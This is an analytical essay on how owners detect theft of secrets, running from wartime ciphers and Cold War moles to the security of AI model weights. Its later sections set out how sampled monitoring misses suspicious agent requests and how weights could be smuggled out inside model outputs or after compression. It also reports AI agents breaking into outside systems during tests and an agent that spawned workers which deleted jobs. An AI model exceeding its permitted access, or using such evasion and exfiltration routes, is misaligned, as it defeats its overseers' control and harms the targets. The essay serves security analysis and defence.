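Some exercises measure protection instead, by having a capable outsider attack the secret. Before the Second World War, the US Navy considered a rotor machine made by Edward Hebern and asked William Friedman, the Army's chief cryptologist, to assess it. Mucklow (2015), in *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine*, recounts that the Navy sent Friedman messages prepared just as its operators would have sent them, without telling him how the rotors were wired. He read them all with little effort. During the war, according to Times Higher Education,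 the Allies had specialist teams attack their own ciphers and monitor their own radio traffic for mistakes. These exercises help estimate p, since a cipher that survives them is less likely to be broken, but they do not show whether the owner would notice if it were.

The German navy could have tested whether the Allies were reading its Triton cipher by radioing a false order for U-boats to meet at an empty spot far from the usual routes. It would have told almost nobody and had a neutral-looking ship watch the place. Direction-finding could not have led the Allies there, because no U-boat would have been transmitting from it. A second false order, sent only by courier, would have tested for a traitor.

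Suppose there was a 5% probability that the cipher was compromised, and that Allied forces had a 30% chance of turning up if they were reading it and a 1% chance otherwise. A visit would have raised the probability of compromise to about 61%. If nobody came, it would have fallen only to 3.6%, because the Allies often held back to protect their source. Repeating the test would have helped, and in August 1943, when the Allies were visiting every refuelling rendezvous, one or two attempts might have been enough.

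### Who discovered the historical cases

The table below adds two spies to the cases already described, both from *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, a CIA history (Royden, 2011). Kim Philby was a Soviet agent whose fellow agent Guy Burgess fled in 1951. Dmitri Polyakov was a GRU colonel who began spying for the FBI in 1962.

| Secret | Time before the owner knew | Discoverer | Means of discovery |
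|---|---|---|---|
| German Enigma traffic | About 34 years | The British government | It announced the break |
| Allied Naval Cipher No. 3 | 8 to 14 months | Allied codebreakers | German messages repeated Allied ones |
| Fellers's reports from Cairo | About 6 months | British codebreakers | Enigma messages cited "a good source" |
| Bomb design, through Fuchs | Nearly 8 years | American codebreakers | Venona decrypts |
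| Bomb research, through Seborer | About 10 years | The FBI | An informant heard of it from a go-between |
| Soviet intelligence telegrams | 1 to 3 years | Soviet intelligence | Agents close to the codebreakers |
| British secrets, through Philby | At least 7 years to suspicion, 19 to proof | British and American officers | Burgess fled, and later so did Philby |
| Soviet secrets, through Polyakov | 18 to 23 years | The KGB | Its agents in the FBI and CIA |
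| Messages sent on Crypto AG machines | Almost 50 years | Journalists | They obtained a CIA history |
| US Navy key lists, through Walker | About 17 years | The FBI | His former wife called |
| SolarWinds' software | Nearly 2 years | FireEye | It investigated a theft of its own tools |
| Microsoft's signing key | Weeks to 7 years | The State Department | An alert on its mailbox logs |

In 10 of the 12 cases, the evidence came from the adversary's side. In the other two, SolarWinds and Microsoft, it came from traces on a computer network. In the Fellers and Naval Cipher No. 3 cases, the owners were reading the adversary's current messages, and they were among the quickest to find out. This suggests that for a theft by a foreign state, d depended more on how well the owner could observe that state than on how closely the owner guarded the secret.

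If we leave out Microsoft's key, the median case in the table lasted about a decade, compared with 122 days for the espionage cases in Mandiant's figures. Part of the gap arises because historians prefer long and damaging cases, while Mandiant counts every espionage case its clients bring.

### The objection from selection

A sceptic could accept everything in the table and still deny that it should make anyone less confident, because it doesn't show how often confident owners were wrong. Historians could have written the same 12 accounts whether 12 out of 1,000 confident owners were wrong or 600 were.

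This objection is correct about p, because counting famous leaks cannot show how often secrets leak. But the formula still gives, for any p, how much evidence the absence of a detected theft provides. The objection also limits what the cases show about d. They prove that capable organizations sometimes had very poor detection, but not how common that was.

The table may also be biased in the other direction, because it omits undiscovered thefts as well as secrets that were kept. Seborer's name became public only in 2019 and the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG only in 2020, so some failures from the same period are probably still hidden.

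A better estimate of p would come from a group of secrets chosen without knowing how they turned out. The high-grade cipher machines of the Second World War come close to such a group. The Allies broke Enigma, Tunny and Purple, the Japanese diplomatic machine, while all three were still in service. According to Meyer, they were not reading Sturgeon. No evidence has emerged that an enemy broke Britain's Typex or America's SIGABA. So about half of these six machines failed without their owners accepting it. The sample is very small, and the machines faced unusually determined enemies, but they were not chosen because they had failed.

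### SIGABA, a machine that deserved its owners' trust

The Americans had much the same reasons to trust SIGABA as the Germans had to trust Enigma. Laurance Safford, a Navy cryptographer, gave six grounds for confidence. The first was that the machine had an astronomical number of alphabets and starting points, and a German officer could have made a similar argument for Enigma. Mucklow puts SIGABA's key space at about 2 × 10³², roughly a trillion times Enigma's 1.6 × 10²⁰.

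Safford's other grounds were better. Friedman had broken Hebern's machine by exploiting the regular movement of its rotors, so the Americans designed SIGABA's rotors to move irregularly. They also prepared spare rotors in case an enemy captured a set. Even with these precautions, they searched enemy messages and questioned prisoners for hints that somebody was reading American ciphers. In one decrypted message, the Japanese naval attaché in Berlin reported that the Germans were getting unsatisfactory results against American communications. He had no reason to think the Americans would read this, so it was much better evidence than a public denial.

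After Germany surrendered, the Americans could check German papers for evidence that their SIGABA cipher machine had been broken. The war diary of a German signals intelligence group recorded that its staff began studying an unknown American machine cipher in March 1944 and stopped in September because the work was "unprofitable at this time". Erich Hüttenhain, the senior German cryptographer, named the American machine his side had broken, a portable Hagelin model, and said he knew of no other type. If we start from an even chance that SIGABA was broken, and assume that the captured papers and prisoners had a 95% chance of revealing a break, finding no sign of one reduces the probability to about 5%.

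Some doubt remains about whether anyone broke SIGABA. American interrogators avoided pressing German air force cryptologists about it, for fear of arousing their curiosity, and the captured papers could not show what the Soviet Union had achieved. Germany also put little effort into attacking such machines because its experts believed they could not be broken, so SIGABA's survival does not prove that it would have withstood an attack on the scale of Bletchley Park's. A museum catalogue from the US Department of Defense says there is "no known instance" of anyone breaking SIGABA messages. NSA's *SIGABA/ECM* (2021) goes further, calling it the only machine system of the war to remain completely unbroken. The catalogue's wording is safer, partly because Hüttenhain said his side had not broken Typex either.

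In the last months of the war in Europe, the American services suspected that an enemy had got hold of a SIGABA, and General Eisenhower ordered new rotors for all 10,060 machines. The suspicion later proved false. Each machine took 15 rotors, so the order came to about 150,000. The women who wired them averaged 14 a day each, so 200 women would have needed about 54 working days. That was a significant use of wartime labor, but the new rotors would have restored security if the suspicion had been true, and replacing them didn't require accusing anyone.

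NSA's *Changing Machines* records that after the war the services feared continued use might make SIGABA vulnerable, even though it had kept wartime messages secure.

### Ultra as a secret that lasted

Ultra is usually cited as an example of German overconfidence, because Germany kept trusting Enigma while Britain was reading its messages. But Ultra is also evidence that a large organization can keep a secret for decades. Thousands of people worked on it, and Britain kept it officially secret for almost 30 years after the war.

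Secrecy alone may not explain Ultra's long life, because the Germans most concerned dismissed both the warning of August 1943 and the Polish book of 1967. Their confidence was therefore part of the reason, and it protected the Allies even after the secret had leaked.

The Soviet Union probably knew about Ultra as well. Philby worked in the British counterintelligence section that helped set up an American counterpart, and Robarge (2009) notes in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* that this American branch received raw Ultra material. A Soviet agent in Philby's position could hardly have missed it. So whether Ultra counts as a well-kept secret depends on which adversary we mean, and the same is true of any claim that a secret is safe.

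### Angleton and the cost of certainty

James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, had learned from Ultra and from Philby's betrayal how thoroughly one side could deceive the other. He became convinced that the KGB had agents high in the CIA. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, supported him. At first Golitsyn knew of only one Soviet agent connected with the CIA, code-named Sasha, who had worked in Germany, and he ruled out an agent as senior as the head of a country desk. By October 1964, after gaining access to CIA files, he had named five members of staff and said that there could be 30.

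Royden describes how the two men came to treat the existence of these agents as certain and asked only who they were. In the formula, this means setting p to 1. The probability after silence is then also 1 for any d below 1, however many investigations fail. The German navy had come close to the opposite error of setting p to 0, which would have meant that no warning could raise the probability.

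Angleton also counted contrary evidence in favour of his theory. Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, made contact in 1962 and defected in 1964. He exposed a Soviet agent in the British Admiralty but said that the KGB had none in the CIA. Angleton and Golitsyn concluded that the KGB had sent him to protect its agents there, and that any later defector who vouched for him must be a fraud too. It was reasonable to suspect him, because an enemy might well send a false defector. But if a report of a mole would have raised the probability that one existed, a report that there was none should have lowered it, at least slightly. Otherwise nothing a defector said could have counted against the theory.

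The CIA held Nosenko in isolation for more than three years. It forced out Peter Karlow, whose original surname began with K, after the FBI had concluded that he was not Sasha. It froze the career of another officer, Richard Kovich, although investigators never found evidence against him. Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders* reports that about 40 officers came under suspicion, that the CIA seriously investigated 14, and that three later won six-figure compensation. Officers who served at the time said the hunt paralysed operations against the Soviet Union because Angleton regarded almost every Soviet volunteer as a plant. He rejected Polyakov, who became one of the most productive agents in the CIA's history. Sasha turned out to be Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had already stopped working for the CIA.

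Robarge also judges that Angleton did more harm than good, but thinks he was justified in presuming that the CIA had been penetrated too, because the Soviets had a long record of placing agents in Western services and several betrayals had come to light between 1959 and 1963. However, Golitsyn was his only source on where to look. Robarge thinks the journalist David Wise exaggerates in claiming that the hunt "shattered" the agency. Real moles did appear later, and by 1985 Aldrich Ames in the CIA and Robert Hanssen in the FBI had both betrayed Polyakov to Moscow.

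Angleton may therefore have been right to think a mole likely and still wrong to suspect the people he did. Suppose an agency of 10,000 people has a 90% chance of containing at least one mole. If everyone is equally likely to be one, the chance for any particular person is about 1 in 4,300. A clue ten times as likely for a mole as for anyone else raises it to about 1 in 430. An initial K or a posting to Germany was probably weaker evidence than that.

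A high probability of compromise can therefore justify a new cipher or tighter limits on access well before there is enough evidence to dismiss anyone. Eisenhower's new rotors would have worked against any enemy who had captured a machine, while removing Karlow would have helped only if he had been the mole.

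## What is known about the security of AI model weights

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that a state has stolen the weights of a leading American AI model. At least one developer openly says that the most capable states could get past its protections. It is much less clear how likely developers are to notice a theft.

### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND set out its Security Levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Each level describes a set of protections that would probably stop attackers up to a certain strength, defined by the rough size of their operation.

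| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
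| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the last two rows. If it treats an AI company as one target among many, SL4 might keep it out. If its government decides the weights matter more than almost anything else, the agency can spend a hundred times as much, and only SL5 is meant to withstand that. A company can therefore become less safe without weakening its protections if a foreign government comes to want its models more.

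RAND wrote the scale for companies to grade themselves, and grades for named companies are hard to find. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel that covers know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels.

### Which attackers Anthropic says it can stop

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include measures to protect the weights against non-state attackers. Anthropic warned at the time that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

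According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can combine several zero-days (flaws that a software's maker does not yet know about). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping these insiders and states.

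This seems to put Anthropic's stated protection at around SL3 on RAND's scale, or slightly below, because SL3 covers insiders and Anthropic does not claim to protect against sophisticated ones. That is well short of SL5. Anthropic's admission is the opposite of the Naval War Staff's assurances to Dönitz about his cipher, and it is not overconfident about states.

Anthropic could still be overconfident about the attackers it does claim to stop. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay by an outside critic, argues that teams at Google and Amazon, whose data centres run Claude, could obtain the weights if their executives approved. The critic thinks hosting Claude at Microsoft as well made this worse. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the ASL-3 standard.

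Much of this dispute depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider. The policy has defined one as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic promised to stop corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders, so the promise covers a cloud company's engineers, as potential corporate spies, only if they don't fit that definition. The critic does not claim that anyone has taken the weights, and calls the conclusion a best guess.

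Other developers have disclosed less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, but similar frameworks do not guarantee similar security. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) observes that no rival has published a comparable account of failures in its own safeguards. Anthropic may look worse than its competitors partly because it discloses more.

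### How the controls work, and what they leave exposed

The Risk Report lists ten controls on the weights. For example, two people must approve any access, machines run only approved programs, and staff with special privileges in the cloud must prove their identity again every hour. The public version blacks out caveats on six controls, so readers cannot tell which controls have known weaknesses.

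One of the ten, a limit on how fast data can leave the network, takes advantage of the size of the weights. Suppose a model fills one terabyte and the network lets out one megabyte per second. Copying the model would take more than 11 days even if the thief used the whole connection. A thief who used only a hundredth of the connection, to blend in with ordinary traffic, would need about three years. The source code that Aleynikov took from Goldman Sachs would have passed through the same connection in less than a minute. The limit does not help if the thief can reach the weights by another route, such as a second data centre with looser rules.

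A limit on data also does little to protect what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learned two years' worth of them could therefore train an equally good model with roughly an eighth of the computing power. Researchers know these techniques and discuss them in chat messages and at conferences. The experts RAND consulted thought that spies with any level of resources had a good chance of getting them through human sources.

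RAND therefore gives know-how a separate five-level scale, with compartmentalization as its main principle. At the top two levels, staff would work in isolated, shielded buildings, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and on whom they talk to. A company could reasonably protect its weights to level 4 and its know-how only to level 2 if it thought the weights were the more likely target. Stealing the know-how would then be a much easier way for a spy to help a rival catch up.

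In late October 2026, thezvi reported in the weekly AI newsletter *AI #192* that red-teamers (friendly testers) had got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat system, through flaws in other companies' software. He does not suggest that they reached any weights, but a hostile intruder with the same access could have read a lot of research discussion.

Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies. AI models are improving attackers' tools faster than defenders are improving their defenses. As the company checks its customers more strictly and makes its models harder to copy through ordinary use, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

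### The public record on theft

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access the companies' weights, and for details of their defences. Alper reports the letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, and notes that few cases of stolen weights are known.

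None of the five companies appears to have published a reply, and an earlier request suggests that a reply might not settle much. In August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. His office describes both answers as incomplete in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Khanna's question also covers only attempts that the companies noticed. A proposal that Anthropic (2026) made in June, which counts the exfiltration of weights as a "critical safety incident", would have the same limit, because a company cannot report an incident it has missed.

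The best-documented prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerns know-how about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. According to the US Justice Department's indictment of March 2024, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google noticed a separate upload in early December 2023, and Ding told its investigator that he had deleted the files. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. It searched its records only after that, and found the earlier copying, which had begun about 19 months before. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

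Google's logs had recorded the copying all along, but nobody checked them until news came from outside the company. In this respect the case is more like those of Fuchs and Walker than that of the State Department, where an alarm went off within weeks.

The closest public case to a theft of weights happened at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two break-ins. Fireworks discovered one on 6 October and attributes it to a well-known criminal group seeking money. On 24 October, intruders used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks notified customers of the second break-in on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

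It is unclear what the intruders took. Greig mentions customers' datasets and "other AI-related data" in connection with the later break-in. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the intruders in the earlier break-in reached partly built AI models in some cases. Partly built models normally include weights, so if the intruders copied any of these models, they probably stole weights. Neither account reports that a leading developer lost a model. But if ordinary criminals could get this far at a company valued at $17.5 billion, Anthropic has good reason to worry about the uneven security of outside suppliers.

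### Jacob Coxon's claim about Chinese spies

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, for three years in all, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David in an interview that he was 90% sure China already had spies in both companies.

Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) gives the fullest account of Coxon's reasons. He said that people inside the companies talked about the subject, sometimes as a joke. He named nobody, objected to stereotyping people by nationality, and said he did not want a witch hunt. He also acknowledged he was not an expert in security procedures. World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that he offered no evidence and that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called his claim very irresponsible.

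Coxon's figure is therefore an opinion. It might still be right, because large organizations with valuable secrets attract spies. If a company had 5,000 employees, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy would be about 92%. If only 50 of those employees could reach the weights, the chance of a spy among them would be about 2.5%. That second chance would be higher in practice, because spy recruiters would target those 50, as they did with the Manhattan Project. Even so, Coxon could be right about the spies and the weights could still be safe.

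Coxon said that the companies do not run background checks on their staff, a subject he might know more about from experience. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he wants mandatory checks and perhaps hiring rules like those of aerospace companies. He expects an eventual ban on Chinese citizens, which he called a little sad because they are his friends. A ban would also exclude many top researchers. World Journal quotes an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States come from China and 37% from the United States itself. Groves faced a similar choice between security and expertise when he cleared Oppenheimer.

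Anthropic lists the same danger in its October 2026 filing to go public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing mentions attacks by states, theft by insiders, applicants using false identities to get hired, and outsiders pressuring employees. This does not confirm Coxon's claim, since companies going public routinely list a wide range of possible risks.

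### How developers found out about the incidents of 2026

Several AI models broke into other organizations' computers in 2026 while their developers or outside evaluators were testing or training them. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but they show how long a developer can take to notice something serious that its own systems are doing.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. This was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. An agent is an AI model that acts on a computer with little supervision.

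Anthropic's cases took longer to become public. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems after an outside evaluation environment gave them internet access by mistake (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The earliest was in April, according to Anadolu Agency, so Anthropic took at most about four months to find out, and possibly much less, since companies often investigate before they announce anything. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, but it could have learned of this well before the announcement.

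The UK's AI Security Institute noticed another incident in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorized actions against real targets. The institute reported this on 4 August. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its Risk Report ten days later.

The Risk Report also describes more ordinary security failures. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at other companies had obtained a digital key to models they were not supposed to use. This access had been possible for several weeks, and Anthropic's monitoring had not found the problem. Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

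In another failure, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated Anthropic's models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. The fault itself therefore caused the absence of alerts, much as a dead beacon caused the silence that misled the searchers for Flight 447. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

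In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent a task on a cluster of sensitive machines. That agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of running jobs. The agents were discovered because of this damage. Copying the weights would cause no such damage, so nothing would force the owner to investigate.

Some of this monitoring works by sampling. Anthropic checks every response in one large category of its agents' work but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. If a monitor picks each request independently with probability r, the chance that it sees at least one of n suspicious requests is

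1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At 0.2%, that comes to about 18% for 100 requests, and reaching an even chance takes almost 350. The monitor then has to recognize what it has seen. Early in 2026, an evaluator from METR, an organization that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to get around the system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

These figures describe how well Anthropic monitors its models' behaviour. A thief stealing weights would have to get past other controls, such as the data limit and the rule that two people approve access, and those might work much better. The incidents are also a biased sample, because companies disclose embarrassing failures more readily than quiet successes. They can't be used to estimate the probability of detecting a theft of weights, but they are a reason to doubt that it is close to 1. Unless that probability is high, "we have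 seen no theft" is weak evidence by the formula for silence.

No developer appears to have published how often its staff noticed when a tester copied a large marked file out of the protected system, though that figure would help most.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights, and may have more or fewer of them than the original. It tends to learn what the questions covered and may miss the rest.

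In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

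A billion tokens of English take up roughly four gigabytes, much smaller than the weights of a large model, but that text can still be valuable. Anthropic's test for a successful distillation attack requires only about 10,000 transcripts, provided that they produce a real improvement in skills such as coding, hacking or biology.

The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that led some American officials to talk of sanctions. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 did not come out until that August. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The mistake is a reason not to rely on every detail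 of the advisory, but it does not refute the general charge, which OpenAI and Anthropic have also made. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports that China rejects the claim that its developers have used distillation unfairly.

Distillation is easier to detect than a copied file, because every question passes through the developer's service and can leave a record. The Chinese companies therefore spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, so that no single provider saw the whole pattern. The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, to compare records with other developers, and to alter their models' answers slightly when they suspect distillation.

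Anthropic already shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and the summary makes poorer training material. When its staff trained models on transcripts rewritten this way, the models improved clearly less at coding and hacking than with the originals, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

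Distillation also makes it harder to infer a theft of weights from a rival's progress. If a Chinese model suddenly matches Claude, its makers may have distilled Claude, stolen Anthropic's know-how, stolen the weights, or done good work of their own. Distillation is probably part of the explanation, so an analyst could easily stop there, as German investigators did with direction-finding. A developer could test for a stolen copy by asking strange questions that no distiller would think to ask, since the copy would at first answer even these almost exactly as the original does. But the test requires access to the rival's model, and a government that had stolen the weights could run them in private.

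## Whether the historical cases apply to AI model weights

Without published detection rates, people who worry about stolen weights often argue from history. Their argument has three steps:

1. States have stolen the prized secrets of capable defenders, who went on believing the secrets were safe.
2. The conditions that hid those thefts also hold at AI developers.
3. So a developer's confidence, or its silence about theft, should count for little unless somebody has tested whether it would notice one.

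The first step requires only that such thefts happen, not that they are common, so the cases of Enigma, the atomic bomb and Microsoft's signing key are enough. The second step is harder to establish.

### Who argues this way

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024 in Situational Awareness, a series of essays on the race to build AI that matches human experts. He thinks too many smart people underrate espionage, and he lists what states have already done, including stealing 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He compares losing the weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. Weights are a finished product that needs only computers to run, whereas a bomb design was useless without plutonium.

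Aschenbrenner also describes a case where secrecy worked. In the fall of 1940 Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, a possible material for reactors, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly. He had no American figures to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the German effort. That probably overstates the effect of one measurement, but Fermi's results did stay secret.

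The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, went further and assumed that China had fully penetrated every American AI lab and was downloading all their research and code every night. If finding no sign of theft is always consistent with nightly downloads, no investigation could make the theft seem less likely. Angleton held his belief in Soviet moles in much the same way.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some writers who have studied atomic espionage with AI in mind make a narrower case than Aschenbrenner's. They expect spies to matter most if progress in AI depends on a few ideas that one person can explain to another, and less if it depends mainly on computing power. However, a thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the computing power used to train them.

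### Copying a very large file

The British intercepted German radio messages with their own aerials, and no German instrument could have detected the interception. Someone stealing weights usually has to get into the developer's network and move a file of perhaps several terabytes out of it. The developer can log that transfer and limit its speed. This large difference from Enigma makes the second step of the argument weaker for weights than for ciphers.

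Logs help only if somebody reads them, as Google learned in the Linwei Ding case. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of controls for RAND's highest level, calls for hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, a physical limit that works "even if attempts go undetected". The third step of the argument should therefore also allow a developer to base its confidence on a limit that outsiders have tried and failed to get around.

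A cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs it must send to users, and a popular model sends a great deal of text. An intruder who controlled a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose rerunning the same questions on a trusted machine and comparing the answers. Even uncompromised machines sometimes give slightly different answers, so the intruder could still hide a little data in those differences. For a one-terabyte model with heavy traffic, they estimate that these checks would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

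According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, which is also roughly 200 days. A Chinese thief who took that long to steal one of the best American models would end up with a model about as good as Chinese developers could have built by then. But Rinberg and colleagues tested models far smaller than the leading ones, and their checks cover only this route out of the network. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also warns that compression weakens the protection that a model's large size provides, though it lists strict upload limits among the most effective defences.

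### Who needs access to the file

Fuchs had to know the bomb's design to work on it, but most AI researchers don't need a copy of the weights. They can question a model, and often adjust it, through software that doesn't give them access to the file. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, makes this point in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), and says that the strictest isolation would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. A developer could therefore limit access to its weights much more tightly than Groves could limit knowledge of the bomb at Los Alamos.

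Some people still have to run the machines, and they are more like John Walker than Fuchs, since Walker could sell a key list without understanding it. Anne Neuberger, the National Security Agency's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden leaked its files, told AI Frontiers that the agency began treating trusted insiders as a possible threat. It now watches staff for unusual behaviour and requires two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks. Anthropic has a similar rule for access to its weights. Such a rule should stop a lone traitor, but not an intruder who has taken over both people's accounts or found a flaw in the software that enforces it.

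The historical cases apply much more directly to know-how than to weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how its AI systems were designed. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He still thinks the secrets can be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough.

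He compares the labs to trading firms, whose staff could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly don't. A trading firm has a rough test of its secrecy, though, because a strategy usually makes less money once competitors copy it. A lab can't use its model's performance as a similar test, because theft doesn't change how well the model works.

### Developers as judges of their own security

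The German navy's communications division both issued ciphers and judged whether they were safe. AI developers likewise choose their own protections, decide how hard to look for intruders, and tell the public how secure they are. In letters that Alper describes, Representative Khanna wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

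Developers are not quite as isolated as the German navy was. Outside testers examine some of their systems, former employees speak to journalists, and researchers publish methods that others can check. Rinberg and colleagues, for instance, one of whom works at Anthropic, have released the code for their study. But outsiders still cannot tell from any of this whether a particular developer's staff would notice a theft.

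Commercial pressure is another reason to doubt that they would. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, admits in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a hacked company may face no consequences if the public never finds out. Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% slowdown from a security measure could be worth it for the country but harmful to a lab that adopts the measure alone.

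Developers have even less reason to look for past thefts than to prevent new ones. Unlike a navy, which can restore its security by replacing a broken cipher, a developer that discovers a theft cannot get its weights back, and it faces an embarrassing announcement, probably an official inquiry, and worried investors. The search is still worth making because it may show how the thief got in and so help protect the next model. But a manager who cannot do both will usually improve security rather than search two-year-old logs.

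### Whether a thief's gains would show

According to The Washington Times (2024), a security official at an American lab told a colleague that the lab had no concern about Chinese theft because no model resembling its work had emerged in China. The official apparently assumed that if China had stolen a model, a Chinese company would have released something just as good. Captain Bonatz made the same mistake when he assumed that the Allies would have boasted of breaking Enigma. The newspaper heard the story from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Harris had heard it from an insider and would not name the lab. The story is weak evidence about labs in general.

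A state would have good reasons to use stolen weights quietly. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer can train a model to respond to a secret passphrase. If the state sold access to the stolen model, the developer could type the passphrase to check whether the model was its own. Exposure would hurt the state diplomatically, and the developer would probably tighten its security. The state would also not make much money, since the developer could most likely run the model more cheaply.

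So a state would probably run the stolen model privately for hacking, surveillance or its own AI research. If a thief is that unlikely to release something recognizable, the absence of a release should barely lower anyone's estimate of the risk.

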